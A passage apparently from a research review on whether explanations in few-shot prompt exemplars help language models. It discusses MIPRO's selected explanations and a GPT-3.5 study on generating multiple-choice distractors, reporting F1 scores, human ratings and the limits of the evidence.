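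For prompts with three or ten exemplars, MIPRO produced six explanations for each exemplar and used validation scores to choose among them. The chosen explanations mostly worked better than human-written ones. However, the human explanations came straight from the discussions without selection, so the comparison is biased in favour of the model's explanations.

### Writing wrong answers for exams

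Alhazmi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write distractors, the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. For each training question, they gave a model the correct answer and the existing distractors and had it explain them. This is a form of rationalization, and they did not filter the explanations. The final prompt contained the five most similar questions, and the researchers compared versions with and without the explanations.

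This design comes closer than the other two projects to isolating the effect of the reasoning. The score is an F1 based on how many of the model's three main suggestions match the exam's own distractors. Explanations raised it from 16.5 to 17.0 on the science set SciQ but lowered it by up to 0.8 points on four other sets. The exemplars helped much more than the explanations. On the science set MCQL, the score was 13.8 with no exemplars, 24.4 with similar ones, and 23.6 when those included explanations.

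Matching the exam's own options is a crude measure, because a question can have many good distractors. For a question whose answer is "water", the exam used hydrogen, air and oxygen. Without explanations in its exemplars, the model suggested hydrogen peroxide, carbon dioxide and ammonia, which are reasonable but match none of the exam's options. With explanations, it suggested oxygen, hydrogen and carbon, two of which match. However, human raters preferred the distractors written without explanations, scoring them 4.14 out of 5 for relevance and 3.51 for difficulty, compared with 3.74 and 3.15 for those written with explanations. They rated only 30 questions, so the difference is uncertain.

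The order of the output may have limited the benefit. The paper's notation puts the explanation after the distractors. If the prompts did the same, the model wrote its reasoning too late to improve the distractors.
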